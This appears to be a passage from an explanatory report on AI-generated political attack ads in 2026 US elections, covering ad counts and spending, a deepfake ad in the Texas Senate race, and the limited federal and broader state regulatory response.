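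In 2026 AI became a regular part of paid attack ads. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) counted 33 ads made or enhanced with AI in May and at least 164 by early September, with just under $80 million spent on them. Republican candidates and groups sponsored 80% of the ads in the September count, and 69% of the ads in that count carried no notice that AI had been used. *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (Solender, 2026) gives the project's count by 11 October as 220 ads and $137 million. The project misses some ads because it finds them through press reports, disclaimers and its own staff. Its totals also include ads that used AI only for some of their visuals.

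Some of the ads showed things that never happened. In Texas, Ken Paxton's Senate campaign ran one in which his Democratic opponent, James Talarico, appeared to deface a Bible with crayon. Identifiable sponsors paid to show these fabrications to voters. The danger in Edgerton's story was somewhat different, because Jablonowski worried about unpaid posts that nobody could control and regarded advertising as more transparent.

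Talarico won. After the vote, Javaid (2026) reported in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* that Republican strategists thought campaigns were still learning how to use the technology. Republicans ran most of the ads and lost heavily, but the result can't show that the ads had no effect, because Talarico might have won by more without them.

### What Congress and the agencies have done

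Congress has not passed a law on deceptive AI content in elections. In 2023 Representative Yvette Clarke and Senator Amy Klobuchar, whose antitrust bill Edgerton had covered, introduced the REAL Political Advertisements Act, which would have required political ads to disclose their use of AI. Neither chamber voted on it, according to Political Bytes' *AI-generated ads are trickling into political campaigns* (2026). In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI and elections, including a ban on materially deceptive AI content about federal candidates, but the full Senate did not pass them.

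Federal agencies did little more. In July 2024 the FCC proposed requiring broadcasters to tell audiences when a political ad contained AI-generated content, but it did not adopt the rule before the election. That September the Federal Election Commission, which enforces campaign finance law, declined to write new rules for AI, saying that an existing ban on fraudulent misrepresentation applied whatever technology a campaign used. That ban mainly covers candidates who falsely claim to speak for an opponent and people who raise money under false pretences, so many deepfakes fall outside it.

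States have gone further. By October 2026, four prohibited certain deepfakes in political ads and 27 more required some form of disclosure, according to Solender. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no overall difference in AI use between candidates subject to such laws and other candidates. This is only weak evidence that the laws fail, because most cover only deceptive content and the researchers counted all AI use, including routine website text.

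In October 2026 Representative Shontel Brown, an Ohio Democrat, proposed requiring an "AI" symbol or a disclaimer on simulated or altered video and audio of candidates. Axios' *An explosion of AI deepfakes is redefining American elections* (2026) reports that Democrats wanted to require disclosure. Democrats have since won back Congress, and the new senators will include Talarico, who says he tried to ban political deepfakes as a state legislator.
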